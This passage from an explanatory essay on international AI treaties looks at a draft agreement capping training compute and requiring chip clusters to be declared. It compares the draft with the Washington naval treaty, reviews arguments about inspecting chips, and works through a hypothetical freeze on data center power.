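Some existing models were already over the limit, including R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained using about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft would also ban research into more efficient ways to train advanced models, because improved algorithms would otherwise make the thresholds useless.

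Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a declared and monitored facility. Clusters below that limit could remain unmonitored. Large data centers could stay where they were, under private ownership, and keep running older models, but owners of smaller clusters above the limit might have to move their chips to a larger site. If the American government had to seize property, it could use its constitutional power to take it for public use with compensation.

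The 16-chip limit follows from the training thresholds. By the draft's calculation, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. At the same efficiency, a data center with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ in less than three hours. A government that withdrew from the agreement could therefore resume large training runs almost immediately, while a navy that had scrapped its battleships would need years to build more. Scher and colleagues recognize this danger but prefer to keep the chips for safe uses and rely on monitoring.

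The paper cites the Washington treaty twice as a precedent. The treaty shows that governments have accepted limits below what they already had, and a footnote points to its table naming the ships to be scrapped. The paper also compares its register of chips with the lists of capital ships the powers exchanged. The register would list chips that countries could keep, with serial numbers where possible, so it resembles the treaty's list of retained ships more than its scrapping list.

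Unlike the Washington treaty, which set a 5:5:3 ratio, the draft sets the same training limits for everyone, and Scher and colleagues accept that it would give up the American lead. A larger buildout might make China more willing to sign, but it would not get the United States a higher training limit.

### Checking what the chips are doing

A battleship's guns and armor showed what it was for, but the same data center can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were computing.

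Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is fairly optimistic that countries could detect violations of an AI treaty. He reviewed treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, treaties limiting American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest widely used inspection system in each group had no known major failures. Earlier systems failed. One that concentrated on declared nuclear sites repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections.

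Baker concludes that, with advance preparation, governments could reduce the main difficulties of checking AI chips to a level they have managed before with nuclear weapons. Engineers would have to develop secure, affordable inspection methods that do not reveal private data, and governments would need a limited system they could expand quickly. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. But he wrote before anyone had shown that such inspections would work against a determined government, and he did not examine whether countries would want an agreement.

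An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, is more doubtful. It considers a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China to declare any training run above a certain size. To check a declaration, inspectors might need to see how many chips a site had, how they were connected and how heavily the owner used them. The same information could show how quickly a country could mobilize its compute and which sites supported military work. Coe and Vaynman identified this problem in other arms control, and the article argues that AI makes it worse because better analysis tools help inspectors catch violations but also infer secrets from harmless data.

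The article proposes inspection systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected country confirm what the inspectors collected. It calls the idea that this would work against a national government "conjecture," and warns that a country with a large enough lead may see no reason to join. Baker's conclusion depends on much the same unproven technology, so the two disagree mainly about how likely inspectors are to get what they need. Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors on site, because they think reliable monitoring built into the chips could take two to five years to develop.

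### A hypothetical freeze on data center power

Even with perfect inspections, two countries would have to agree on what to count and when. The figures in this example are invented.

| Capacity in gigawatts | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Operating | 30 | 20 |
| Under construction, at full size | 30 | 10 |
| Share of that construction completed | 40% | 50% |
| Planned but not begun | 10 | 40 |

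Suppose both states finish their current construction within two years, are halfway through their planned sites by then, and finish everything within four years. Under a freeze, they could count only operating capacity, give credit for work done on unfinished sites as Hughes did with ships, or count everything planned. The next table gives A's capacity first, with the ratio in parentheses.

| What the freeze counts | Now | In two years | In four years |
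|---|---|---|---|
| Operating capacity | 30 to 20 (10:6.7) | 60 to 30 (10:5) | 70 to 70 (10:10) |
| Operating capacity plus work done | 42 to 25 (10:6) | 65 to 50 (10:7.7) | 70 to 70 (10:10) |
| All planned capacity | 70 to 70 (10:10) | 70 to 70 (10:10) | 70 to 70 (10:10) |

State A would get its best ratio by waiting two years and counting only operating capacity. If the freeze had to start now, A would want credit for unfinished work. State B would want to count all planned capacity or wait four years. If A refused to count sites B had not begun, B would prefer to count only capacity already operating, because A has more under construction.

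B's position depends on whether A believes B will build what it has planned. If both states thought each planned site had a one-in-four chance of completion, they would expect A to end up with about 62.5 gigawatts and B with 40 without a freeze, a ratio of 10:6.4. B would then do slightly better by accepting a freeze at today's operating capacity, which would set the ratio at 10:6.7, and A would insist on credit for its unfinished sites.

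Announcing a future date for the freeze would also give both states a reason to rush construction. Owners can often open a data center one hall at a time, so a state could switch on part of a site just before the deadline and claim that the site was operating. Every large site could then cause a dispute like the one over whether a single ship, the Mutsu, was finished.

Electrical power is a rough measure of compute, much as tonnage was of fighting strength. If A's chips did twice as much work per gigawatt as B's, today's operating ratio of 10:6.7 would be 10:3.3 in compute. B would then want to measure chips instead of electricity, and A would have to let inspectors see inside its buildings to settle the question.
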